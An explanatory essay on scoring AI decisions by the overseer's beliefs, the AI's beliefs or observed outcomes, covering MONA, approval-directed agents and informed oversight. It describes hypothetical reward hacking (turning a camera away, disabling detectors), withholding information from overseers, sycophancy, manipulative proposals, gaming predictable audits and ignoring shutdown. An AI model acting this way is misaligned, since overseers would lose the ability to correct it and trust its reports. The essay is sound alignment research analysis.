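# Scoring AI decisions: the overseer's beliefs, the AI's beliefs, or the outcome

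## Three ways to score a decision

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. These adjustments shape the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned largely in this way. According to Google's 2016 *AlphaGo* announcement, the developers first trained the program's neural networks on 30 million moves from expert games, until the networks could predict the human move 57% of the time. The program then played thousands of games against itself, and training strengthened the strategies that won.

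In Go, the rules settle who has won, and that result provides the reward. Most work has no such rule. When an AI system drafts a contract or plans a delivery, someone has to decide how many points each decision deserves, and the policy will learn to do whatever earns points. The "overseer" is whoever or whatever does the scoring: a person, a team, another model, or people with models to help them. The overseer could score a decision by how good it looks to them beforehand, by how good it looks given everything the AI knows, or by how it turned out. These scores differ when the AI knows something that the overseer does not, or when the overseer cannot properly see what happened.

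### The three standards in symbols

Let V(x) be the value that the overseer places on an outcome x. Let p(x | a) be the probability that the overseer gives to x if the AI takes action a, and let q(x | a) be the AI's own probability for it. (An AI's "belief" need mean no more here than the probability that its choices track.) The score for action a is then:

- under overseer-belief scoring, Σ p(x | a) · V(x), the value that the overseer expects before seeing any consequences;
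- under AI-belief scoring, Σ q(x | a) · V(x), the value to expect given what the AI knows;
- under outcome scoring, V(y), where y is the outcome that the overseer observes afterwards.

V is the same in every line because every standard uses the overseer's view of what is worth wanting. The standards differ in which account of the facts they use.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for the research organisation Ought, illustrate the contrast between foresight and hindsight with an AI that advises a business. A developer can train the AI on the returns from trades, product launches and hiring decisions, so that it learns to pick what looks good in hindsight. Or the developer can train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has AI tools to help think them through. They also describe a design between the two, in which a black-box predictor of long-term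 results chooses among options that look about equally good to people beforehand.

AI-belief scoring is harder to carry out than the other two because nobody can look up q. Asking the AI does not reliably reveal q, since the AI is scored on its answer too. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing a laser sensor for cars. It proposes buying a $225 safety standard because, it says, it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The AI may really be unsure, or it may already know the answer and have learned in training that auditors like such proposals.

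### A bridge with a strain gauge

Suppose an AI driving a delivery truck reaches a bridge. Crossing is worth +10 if the bridge holds and −500 if it collapses, and a detour is worth 0. The overseer, who knows only that such bridges rarely fail, puts the chance of collapse at 1%. The AI has read a strain gauge on the bridge and puts the chance at 30%.

| Standard | Score for crossing | Better choice by that score |
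|---|---|---|
| Overseer-belief scoring | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9 | Cross |
| AI-belief scoring | 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 500 = −143 | Detour |
| Outcome scoring | +10 or −500, averaging −143 if the AI is calibrated | Detour |

"Calibrated" means that about 30% of the bridges to which the AI gives a 30% chance of collapse do collapse. In a thousand such crossings, 700 gain 10 each and 300 lose 500 each, for an average of −143 per crossing.

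Crossing scores higher than the detour only if the chance of collapse is below 10/510, or just under 2%. The overseer's estimate is below that threshold and the AI's is above it, so their scores favour different actions. An overseer who estimated 3% would still have scored the detour higher, despite underestimating the danger tenfold.

So overseer-belief scoring trains the AI to drive onto a bridge that it has good evidence is unsafe. Outcome scoring trains it to turn away, even if the overseer never learns that the gauge exists. The AI must choose before anyone knows the outcome, and the choice that earns the most over many trials is the one with the highest average value under the AI's own best probabilities. An AI rewarded for accurately observed outcomes therefore acts on its own beliefs, and the developer gets the benefit of AI-belief scoring without having to read those beliefs. This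 takes many trials, because seven crossings in ten end well and earn +10, so a handful can easily teach the AI to cross.

The argument also depends on y, the observed outcome, matching what happened. Suppose the overseer records only a fraction d of collapses and counts the rest as safe crossings. Crossing then scores 10 − 153d on average. With perfect records (d = 1), this is −143, as before. If the records miss at least 94 of every 100 collapses, the average score is positive and the AI learns to cross.

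Records that bad would be unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI that can influence the record could make them bad deliberately. If it can first turn the inspection camera away, for a 1-point penalty, crossing earns a net 9 points whatever happens to the bridge. The AI still acts on its own beliefs, but they are now beliefs about the camera.

### Reward hacking

Turning the camera away is reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The paper distinguishes single-step hacks, such as one false delivery report, from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. The camera trick is a multi-step hack because turning the camera away earns nothing without the crossing, and the crossing averages −143 if the camera is not turned away.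 Multi-step hacks tend to be harder to catch, partly because early steps can spoil the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones.

Reward hacking is different from overfitting, in which a system does well in training and badly in new situations. A policy can carry over perfectly to new situations and still optimise the wrong reward. Developers usually respond by changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, which works only as long as they can notice it.

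An AI can hack any standard that someone has to apply. Under outcome scoring it can target the record of what happened, and under overseer-belief scoring it can target the overseer's impression. For example, language models that learn from human ratings can become sycophantic, telling people what they probably want to hear, which Farquhar and colleagues count as a single-step hack. Ought argues that outcome measures cannot fully separate what seems good from what is good, so a capable enough system will compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that is the easier way to a high evaluation. An overseer judging a decision in advance can also mistake what seems good for what is good. But scoring by the overseer's beliefs removes the direct reward for tampering with the evidence of what happened, since that evidence no longer enters the score.

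Ought also has a more practical objection. Outcome scoring works only if the outcome is known before training ends, and collecting data on the effects of a government policy, or of a vaccine over decades, is somewhere between expensive and impossible.

### When the overseer underrates a good action

The overseer can also overestimate the risk. If the overseer puts the chance of collapse at 5% and the AI, using the gauge, puts it at 0.1%, crossing scores −15.5 by the overseer's beliefs and about +9.5 by the AI's. Scoring by the overseer's beliefs then trains the AI to take a needless detour.

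The best-known real case comes from AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page describes the program's move 37 in the second game as a 1 in 10,000 choice. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

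If a panel of professionals had scored each move as the program made it, move 37 would have lost points, and training would have pushed the policy away from such moves. Training on wins and losses pushed the policy toward them instead. The odds of 1 in 10,000 prove little by themselves about superhuman insight, since Google DeepMind gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. The commentators' reaction is better evidence, because skilled judges mistook a strong move for a blunder.

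Farquhar and colleagues concede that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to get from a system whose foresight comes only from its overseer. Byrnes calls this a tax on capabilities. If actions are rewarded only when they look good to the overseer, good actions whose reasons people cannot follow go unrewarded. Long audits with AI assistance reduce this loss but do not remove it.

Go, though, is close to an ideal setting for outcome scoring, because the rules fix the winner and no move can change how the players count the score. Elsewhere, a baffling action may earn a high reward because the strategy is good and new to people, or because a bad strategy has led to a situation so unfamiliar that the reward no longer measures what it should. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people can in general tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask.

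### What the judge has seen, and where the reward goes

The terms scoring "by foresight" and scoring "by results" combine two choices that a developer can make separately. The first is how much of what happened after a decision the judge sees before scoring it. The second is whether the training program also uses later rewards to strengthen earlier actions.

In ordinary reinforcement learning it does. The policy aims at the largest expected value of

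r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the actions after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much the later ones count. An opening move in Go thus earns credit for a win two hundred moves on. Myopic optimization sets γ to 0, and each action then answers only for its own immediate score.

In the bridge example, this alone can change what the AI learns, even with the same judge and scoring rule. Suppose the overseer's beliefs determine every score and the AI makes two choices. It first chooses whether to pass the gauge reading to the overseer, who values the information at 1 point, and then whether to cross. If it passes the reading on, the overseer's estimate of the chance of collapse rises to 30%. Crossing would then score −143, so the AI takes the detour and totals 1 point. If it withholds the reading, it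 scores 0 for that step and 4.9 for crossing. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore teaches the AI to withhold the reading whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.2. Myopic optimization teaches it to share the reading, because 1 is more than 0 and the later 4.9 doesn't count toward the first choice.

The two choices combine freely:

| | Later rewards flow back | Each action answers only for its own score |
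|---|---|---|
| Judge scores before the consequences | Step-by-step grades inside ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
| Judge scores after the consequences | AlphaGo's wins and losses | A judge who watches the whole episode, then rates each action in it |

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, fixes both choices. It passes no later reward back to earlier actions, and it does not let the judge's approval depend on observed consequences. Its judge resembles the overseer in Paul Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect their overseer to rate highest.

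Farquhar and colleagues lay out a scale of how much the overseer has seen before scoring an action. At the cautious end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally. Further along, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be given that the AI will finish the job, or delegates that prediction to a research team or a prediction market. Further still, someone plays out the rest of the task in a simulator. At the far end, the overseer watches the real episode to its close and then gives each action the same credit that ordinary reinforcement learning would have assigned. The training is still myopic in form, but cutting off the backward flow of reward no longer makes a difference, because the overseer's scores already include the later consequences. It is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

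### Two meanings of "process supervision"

People use "process supervision" to mean two different things, and the difference follows from these choices. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), it means that the overseer gives feedback on each step of a model's written reasoning about a mathematics problem, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. This definition specifies how finely the overseer grades, but not whether later rewards flow back to earlier steps. If they do, Farquhar and colleagues argue, the system has an incentive to follow a process that looks good and *also* brings a high final reward. Such a process can include any hack that the graders cannot detect.

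The other meaning is a ban on rewarding the AI for real-world consequences. Byrnes attributes it to Holden Karnofsky, who credits Christiano with most of the idea. The AI thinks in isolation and then proposes a step. Auditors judge a sample of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training on their verdicts adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step. No training signal passes through a period when the AI acts on the world and the results come in.

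Byrnes at first thought the proposal was about making the AI's thinking visible, and learned otherwise in a 7,000-word comment thread. Under Karnofsky's definition, training still counts as process-based if the AI brainstorms for five hours in a way nobody can inspect and then proposes to send an email, as long as it had no internet access or human contact during those hours. An overseer who grades steps in OpenAI's sense would have nothing to grade until the email appeared.

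Ought's usage, which Karnofsky's discussion started from, includes some of both. Stuhlmüller and Byun want developers to break long tasks into short ones that people understand, and to supervise each one without using outcome measures. Byrnes thinks their version depends mainly on limiting how much opaque computation happens between visible steps, which Karnofsky's version does not require. The ban on rewarding consequences is now also called MONA, which distinguishes it from the grading of steps.

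## The argument for rewarding what the overseer approves of

MONA descends from a proposal in Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014). Christiano described an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. By contrast, Christiano observed, most people who worried about advanced AI assumed that such systems would pursue goals, and so looked for safe goals to give them.

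Hugh rarely rates anything, because Arthur predicts the ratings. Approval-direction is therefore a rule for how an agent decides, and training an agent to follow it is a separate problem. A developer could train a system on Hugh's ratings and end up with an agent that aims at something else.

Christiano admits that the rule limits Arthur's decisions to the quality of the weaker judge, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. In chess, Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good and passes over better ones that Hugh would misjudge.

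Hugh could still gain a lot from such an assistant, because the ratings that count are those of an imagined Hugh who is far more capable than the real one. The imagined Hugh has powerful computers and a staff of helpers, and can spend hours on a choice that Arthur must make in a second. He can also rate very small choices. If he rates which lines of play a chess program explores, and not just its final move, billions of sensible small choices can add up to play well beyond his own. Arthur can then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor. Christiano even lets the imagined Hugh use hindsight, which MONA later ruled out.

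### Judging an action instead of a future

To score outcomes properly, an overseer must in principle be able to judge the whole future that an action leads to, whereas judging the action itself takes much less. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, illustrates this with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. People could find out which box holds it if they investigated for long enough. To make an AI choose well, the overseer need only work out which box is *more likely* to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. The overseer has to know everything the AI knows, but nothing more. In the notation used earlier, p then draws on the same information as q, and overseer-belief scoring gives the same answer as AI-belief scoring.

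The overseer doesn't need to know more than the AI does, which makes the task much easier. But knowing everything the AI knows is still a lot to ask, and Christiano treats it as an open question whether people with AI assistants can do it. This is the problem of informed oversight.

Approval also lets developers put off decisions they might get wrong. The developer of a goal-directed AI has to settle its goal in advance, along with details such as how it treats tiny probabilities. If the goal is wrong, the AI may never correct it. An approval-directed AI does whatever its overseer favours when the case comes up. Suppose an AI works out that it could learn most about its user's wishes by taking the user's brain apart. Christiano points out that predicting the user's disapproval doesn't require great intelligence. The same reasoning applies to an AI that thinks it could serve people better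 by ignoring an instruction to shut down.

Christiano also expects approval-directed agents to fail gently. If Hugh, the overseer, feels apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur, the AI, starts doing slack work, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might fix it.

The apathetic Hugh is a favorable example, though, because his errors are careless and the argument depends on Arthur not looking for them. Training on ratings favors any action that rates well, including those rated well by mistake. Christiano accepts that, in a system trained this way, merely looking at a proposed action could distort a person's judgment, and reports that some safety researchers regard this as a deal-breaker.

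### Approval for the thinking as well

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to think, and that thinking might involve pursuing goals. For example, Arthur might run a calculation because it will help produce a good prediction. Christiano proposes making these internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly.

This could make Arthur safer than an agent that only maximises Hugh's approval. Suppose Hugh would rate a misleading report highly because he would not see through it. An agent that maximises ratings has a reason to find that report and submit it. Also requiring approval for each step of the agent's thinking removes that reason, because Hugh would not approve of a search for his own blind spots.

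The regress has to end, since even working out what Hugh would approve of requires a computer to move data around. At the lowest level, Arthur just follows its program or a learned habit. Christiano sees no special difficulty in this, because goal-directed programs also move data around without reasoning about their goals.

The middle layers are harder to design. Christiano describes two options: each internal decision could aim to raise the rating of the final action, or each could have its own approval function, which rates that decision on its merits. He prefers separate approval functions where they are feasible. But standard training methods only crudely connect the value of an internal step to the value of the result, and if the connection is too crude, the system in effect goes back to doing whatever raises the final rating. One reader of the original proposal objected that internal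 approval merely moves Hugh's errors down a level. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since Hugh can misjudge a line of thought as well as an action, but Christiano hopes the overseer will be smarter than the process that generates the proposals. In 2014 he wrote that whether an intelligent agent can be built without goal-directed parts inside it was probably the most important question to follow up.

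### How to rate a gamble

Even an overseer who knows more than the agent can give ratings that teach the agent to be reckless. In Christiano's example, Arthur, the agent, thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing, because there is a 99% chance that Hugh knows the bridge is sound and prefers crossing. So Arthur crosses, however terrible a collapse would be.

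In the earlier delivery truck example, crossing made sense only if the chance of collapse was below about 2%. Under ratings of 1 and 0, the agent crosses whenever the chance is below 50%, because it chooses the action most likely to be best and ignores the size of the possible loss.

Christiano gives two remedies. Hugh can give the rating of 1 to the action that was best *ex ante*, given the information Arthur had, so that crossing rates highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or Hugh can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very bad rating for crossing an unsound bridge and only a small penalty for needless caution. The table applies each method to an agent that puts the chance of collapse at 30%. The stakes-based ratings rescale the truck's values so that a collapse (−500) scores 0 and a safe crossing (+10) scores 1, which puts the detour (0) at 0.98.

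| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge is sound | Rating if it is unsound | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 for the action that was best ex ante | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Detour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By what is at stake | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Detour | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both remedies lead to the detour, but Hugh must know what Arthur believed to rate actions ex ante. To rate by the stakes, he only has to know about the bridge, because Arthur weighs the possible ratings by its own probabilities. A well-informed overseer's ratings can therefore have the same effect as scoring by the AI's beliefs without anyone reading those beliefs, much as accurate outcome scores can. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. Neither remedy helps if Hugh knows less about the bridge than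 Arthur does.

### Why long-term rewards contain forecasts

In a later essay on designing rewards, Christiano argues that even outcome scoring requires the overseer to make predictions when decisions have distant effects. Someone who cares only about human happiness may still want an AI to advance basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. Nobody can train a system by waiting forty years for each reward, so the reward has to include the overseer's forecast of what the research will lead to and a judgment of how good that would be.

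The overseer can still carry out the action and watch its short-term effects before scoring it. On this view, scoring by results also relies on prediction, and the choice is when to stop watching and start predicting.

Such forecasts can be very noisy. To score giving Alice a cup of coffee, an overseer might estimate her happiness a year from now with the coffee and without it, and subtract. Errors in the two estimates would be much larger than any effect of the coffee. Christiano suggests asking the overseer to compare two actions directly and say how much better one is. The hope is that the errors will shrink along with the difference between the actions. Two agents can then propose rival actions and compete for the higher rating.

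Even with comparison, if the reward contains a person's forecasts, training will not produce better long-term forecasts than that person can make. To get past this limit, Christiano proposes treating good reasoning as a short-term task, which people can supervise, and then letting the reasoning run for longer.

### Wei Dai's question

In the discussion under that essay, the researcher Wei Dai asked why informed oversight was a problem at all. If the overseer cannot see why a proposed action is good, the overseer can give it a low rating. That limits the agent to actions the overseer understands, but developers can strengthen the overseer later. The agent could also submit an explanation with each action.

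Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that such regularities may be important to how people act intelligently. An agent following Dai's rule could never use them. A stronger overseer might come to understand one such action, but by then a stronger agent would have found others that the overseer did not understand. Christiano also doubted that anyone could apply the rule, because every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they do not, so there is no separate class of understood actions to approve.

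Dai argued further that if an action has a good record, the overseer can look at the record and approve. Dai suggested that the agent's only advantage might be a kind of memory gained from training, in which case the overseer could have the training data too. Christiano agreed that the overseer could study the data, but saw no guarantee that this would recover everything the agent had gained from training.

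Trusting the record of past results also brings back the problem that approval was meant to avoid. Suppose someone wants an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it when no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn the reward by disabling whatever would have detected an attack. An overseer who approves of an action because similar ones seemed to work before is relying indirectly on the same detectors. Christiano concluded that an overseer who reasons from past results exposes even an approval-directed agent to this risk, and that an overseer who refuses to use past results gives up a great deal of capability.

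Dai reasonably replied that people who make their own decisions run the same risk. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try several defences, hit on one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it because it seems to work. Christiano had said earlier that overseers who make sophisticated decisions for themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they found them by luck or through a very powerful search. But he also said that people often rely on what has worked before, so the contrast is weaker than it first looks. The remaining difference is effort, since heavy training can find many more errors that look like successes than the few a person stumbles on.

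### Small steps and a smaller aim

Ought's answer to the cap on quality is that nobody has to understand a whole task if people can understand each part. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, even though they hadn't watched a series of similar telescopes succeed or fail.

An AI could help someone decide whether to take iron supplements in the same way. It would clarify the question, search for papers, and check whether each study covered similar people and used a randomised trial. It would then discard the weak studies and summarise the rest, or broaden the question and start again if nothing was left. People can demonstrate or judge each step without waiting to learn whether the supplements helped.

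Ought also argues that training on outcomes alone would make AI good at persuasion well before it was good at policy, because there is plenty of data on whether people kept watching a video or were persuaded in a short chat, but little on whether thirty-year forecasts came true.

Developers can nearly always improve a system on some overall measure by adjusting all its parts together, but as they do so the parts stop having meanings that people can check, and developers may get stuck with the result. A carefully built system might resist this if one of its components reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that blurred the others' roles. Ought concedes that this is a much less stable position, and that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced the structured ones and worked much better. The whole argument depends on whether long tasks can be divided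 into short ones that make sense by themselves, which Ought calls the fundamental problem to solve.

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, had a more modest aim, which Byrnes reconstructs as preventing one feedback loop. An AI does something slightly manipulative or power-seeking, such as gaining influence it should not have, and this helps with the task. Nobody notices, so training strengthens the behaviour, and over time the AI gets bolder and better at hiding it. Karnofsky's ban on rewarding consequences stops the loop from starting.

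Byrnes thinks this works, with the important qualification that the audits still train the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations may become manipulative, and even outright disinformation where the auditors cannot check them. Karnofsky replies that a habit of overselling proposals is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes somewhat tentatively accepts this.

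### Byrnes on hidden aims and lost capability

Breaking the loop does not rule out goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training rewards but departs from what people wanted in new situations. Byrnes explains how this could happen even if every reward comes from an audit. An AI that can think for hours before each proposal will score better if it plans well and can predict the auditors. The auditors care about what will happen next, and their forecasts partly match what does happen. So an AI that wants certain future results will often do well in audits, and training will strengthen that desire. In an unfamiliar situation, the results the AI wants can differ from those the auditors would approve of, and one irreversible action might be enough to put the AI beyond correction.

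Karnofsky replied that this seems noticeably less likely than the danger of directly reinforcing bad behaviour. Byrnes is less reassured. He is mostly optimistic in a related debate, but there he assumes an AI that learns almost entirely by imitating human text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Audits would add little to that kind of training, and he doubts it could produce a transformative AI.

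Byrnes's stronger complaint is that auditing takes too much effort. He thinks this would hurt ordinary work as well as good actions that people cannot follow, such as move 37, discussed earlier. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose to email a bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be exactly the right question, but to know that, the auditor would need to understand the design so far and a good deal of metallurgy. The AI has no stake in the aeroplane, so the auditor has to do more than find the email reasonable. The auditor has to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward, which at the limit means redoing the project.

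Organisations arguably already accept losses of this sort, since managers often stop gifted employees from doing things the managers cannot follow. Byrnes thinks this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because even a lazy or cynical employee knows that there will be a meeting next week and that the recipient may reply to the email. The AI in this scheme has to treat every proposal as if nothing happens after the auditor reads it.

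Byrnes's conclusions assume future systems that learn somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime, and he says they may not hold for language models. He also allows that this approach might have had no disadvantage, or even an advantage, for the AI of 2023, because those systems were not very good at working things out for themselves.

### Ngo's equivalence

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that scoring by approval gives up a lot and gains little. To reward AlphaGo for winning, people only had to recognise a win, but to rate each move in advance they would have had to understand why it was good. Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

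Ngo also denied that cutting off later rewards changes what kind of agent training can produce. Let M(s, a) be the approval that the overseer gives to action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next and γ is the discount factor. An ordinary agent that maximises the discounted sum of R will choose exactly as a myopic agent that maximises M does. Each reward takes away in advance the approval that the next situation makes available, so all that is left to compare is the approval for the present action.

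In the truck example, sharing the strain gauge reading with the overseer earned an approval of 1, and the best next action, the detour, earned 0. Withholding the reading earned 0, and crossing then earned 4.9. Under Ngo's formula, the reward for sharing the reading is 1 and the reward for withholding it is −4.9γ. Crossing later adds a discounted 4.9γ, so withholding totals 0 and the agent shares the reading.

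So every approval scheme has a matching scheme of ordinary reward, and Ngo argued that if long-term planning helps an agent do well under one, it helps under the other. The equivalence assumes that the agent cannot interfere with its own training. If it can, an ordinary agent, unlike a myopic one, has a reason to steer toward situations where it can inflate its reward. Ngo thought agents were very unlikely to stumble on such tampering by chance, and that an agent that tampered on purpose would already have the intentions people needed to prevent.

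Manipulation is a more serious case. Ngo imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor who approves or disapproves of each paragraph. The AI plans a bestseller that contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a good enough prediction will include the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor. A supervisor who cannot predict in that much detail also cannot train the AI to do other detailed work, such as choosing the right bolts months before a rocket needs them. Persuasion could conceivably need finer detail than engineering, so that a rough prediction would be safe and still useful, but Ngo thought it more likely that engineering needs the finer detail.

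Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who later worked on MONA, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an AI that thinks only about the short term. He defended approval on the grounds that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan the best one available, while a small error in approval probably will not. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Shah also saw no point in converting approval into Ngo's equivalent reward, since the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit and the agent would have to work it out again.

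Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, added that the equivalence also holds for agents that nobody would think were seeking power. If every action is given a random score, Ngo's formula still produces a reward for which the agent's random choices are optimal. An argument that approval is dangerous therefore has to include some claim about how people actually approve of things.

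Ngo argued that if a supervisor approves of whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the agent will learn to gain whatever power helps it collect berries, just as it would if it were rewarded for the berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would object on seeing the agent start to take over the world. Ngo replied that a supervisor handing out rewards could object too.

Shah and Ngo eventually agreed that their disagreement was over whether people can judge actions without estimating the consequences. Shah thought they often do. For example, most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and they don't seem to reach that view by forecasting. Both accepted that an overseer weaker than the agent would have to rely on consequences. Shah expected the overseer to be stronger, because a slow combination of people and many AI helpers could supervise a single fast model.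 Ngo was willing to add some approval to training that mostly used later results, but rewarding actions for later results at all restores some incentive for multi-step hacks.

### Turner's objection to aiming at evaluations

By 2022 Turner was attacking approval-directed agents with a different argument. He imagined a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard or about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard. A child who cares about her evaluations has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and a cleverer child will find better ones. Turner thinks any AI that aims at a high grade for its plans will likewise search for plans that make the grader err, even if it never touches the grader's computer and the grader is only a hypothetical Albert Einstein considering the plan. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train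 a grader able to withstand an AI of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader somewhat smarter than the AI.

This applies more to Christiano's decision rule than to training with approval. Turner exempts watching an agent and rewarding it for good behaviour, since an agent that has learned from grades need not care about grades. He also allows that approval-directed agents choose among single actions, which are far fewer than plans. With only a handful of possible actions, there may be little to exploit. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a capable agent to find paragraphs that fool the overseer.

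Internal approval-direction was meant to prevent this search, but it can do so only if a developer can build it. Other replies questioned whether Turner's alternative is any safer. One critic pointed out that an AI with slightly wrong values of its own would also come into conflict with people, and would have no grader to satisfy. To give an AI the right values, developers must reward the right thoughts and plans during training, which requires telling good plans from bad ones. If they can do that reliably, they already have most of the robust grader that Turner says nobody will build.

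A defender of Turner's view answered that developers might instead learn to read the reasons behind an AI's decisions, and so reinforce good motives without judging every plan. The critic counted that as a way of evaluating plans accurately. By then both agreed that it was not obvious which kind of agent was more promising, although the defender still leaned toward giving the AI values of its own.

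## Formal models of an overseer who knows less than the AI

The case for approval is strongest when the overseer knows everything that the AI knows. In *Adequate oversight* (February 2016), Christiano modelled the case where the overseer lacks some of that knowledge. If training rewards an AI with the value that its overseer expects from each action, the AI will choose actions using both its own beliefs and the overseer's. It will use its own beliefs to predict what the overseer will know when scoring the action, and the overseer's beliefs to work out how good the action will look given that knowledge.

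### The hybrid expectation

As before, let p stand for the overseer's probabilities, q for the AI's, and V for the overseer's values. Let e be the evidence that the overseer has when scoring, such as photographs, sensor logs or the AI's own explanation. The score for action a is then

S(a, e) = Σₓ p(x | a, e) · V(x).

The AI may not know exactly what the overseer will have seen, so it maximises the score it expects:

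H(a) = Σₑ q(e | a) · Σₓ p(x | a, e) · V(x).

Under AI-belief scoring, it would maximise Σₓ q(x | a) · V(x). To compare the two, split this second average according to what the overseer might see. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average within each case, weighted by how likely each case is. The AI-belief score is therefore also

Σₑ q(e | a) · Σₓ q(x | a, e) · V(x),

which differs from H(a) only in having q where H(a) has p. Subtracting one from the other gives

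H(a) − AI-belief score = Σₑ q(e | a) · [E_p(V | a, e) − E_q(V | a, e)],

where E_p and E_q are the values that the overseer and the AI would expect. The bracket measures how much the overseer overrates the action, as far as the AI can tell. So the AI earns extra reward for actions that it expects the overseer to overrate. If the overseer overrated every action equally, this would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same.

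The difference disappears if two conditions hold. First, the overseer and the AI share a prior, which means they would agree on every probability if they had the same information. Second, e includes everything the AI knows that bears on the action. An AI that imagines learning e would then have exactly the overseer's information and reach the same conclusion. This remains true even if the overseer knows things the AI does not, because the AI averages over what they might be.

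At the other extreme, the AI knows everything the overseer knows and more. It can then predict e exactly, and H(a) is the overseer's estimate. The AI's extra knowledge about the world has no effect on its choice.

### What the strain gauge is worth

In the truck example, the overseer's 1% chance of collapse and the AI's 30% can both be right, given what each knows. Suppose that the gauges show an alarm on 300 of every 10,000 such bridges, and that 90 of those 300 would collapse under the truck, along with 10 of the other 9,700. The chance of collapse is then 30% for someone who sees the alarm and 1% (100 in 10,000) for someone who cannot read the gauges.

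| What the overseer knows | Score for crossing after an alarm | Score for crossing with no alarm | What the AI learns | Average value per bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 1% average | +4.9 | +4.9 | Always cross | 4.90 |
| The gauge reading | −143 | about +9.5 | Cross unless there is an alarm | 9.19 |

Without the gauge reading, the overseer loses 4.29 points per bridge, nearly half the available value. Of the 100 collapses, 90 happen on bridges where the AI had a warning.

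An overseer can recover the whole loss by reading the gauge only occasionally. Suppose the overseer reads it for a random fraction r of bridges before scoring. After an alarm, the AI expects crossing to score 4.9(1 − r) − 143r, which is negative once r is above about 3.3%. Checking one bridge in 25 is therefore enough to teach the AI to turn back at every alarm, because one score of −143 outweighs many scores of +4.9.

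But this works only if the AI cannot tell which bridges the overseer will check. If it can tell, it will turn back at those bridges and cross the rest. An AI that can influence the checks has an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues give a theorem about when training creates this kind of incentive.

The overseer also has to interpret the reading correctly. An overseer who thinks most alarms are false might raise the estimate from 1% to only 1.5%, and crossing would still score +2.35.

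### Arguments the overseer never meets

The derivation treats the overseer and the AI as ideal reasoners, who immediately see everything that follows from their evidence. Real reasoners don't, so an overseer can have all of the AI's data without knowing what the AI knows. For example, both might have the same gauge records, but only the AI might work out that the pattern means a cracked girder.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, states the problem for an overseer who is smarter than the AI. The overseer wants to give scores that lead the AI to choose the best actions it can, judged by the overseer's values. This works if each score is an efficient estimate relative to the AI, meaning that the AI cannot predict which way the score will be wrong. Even a smarter overseer can fail to do this, because the AI may have thought of something while choosing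 its action that the overseer never thinks of.

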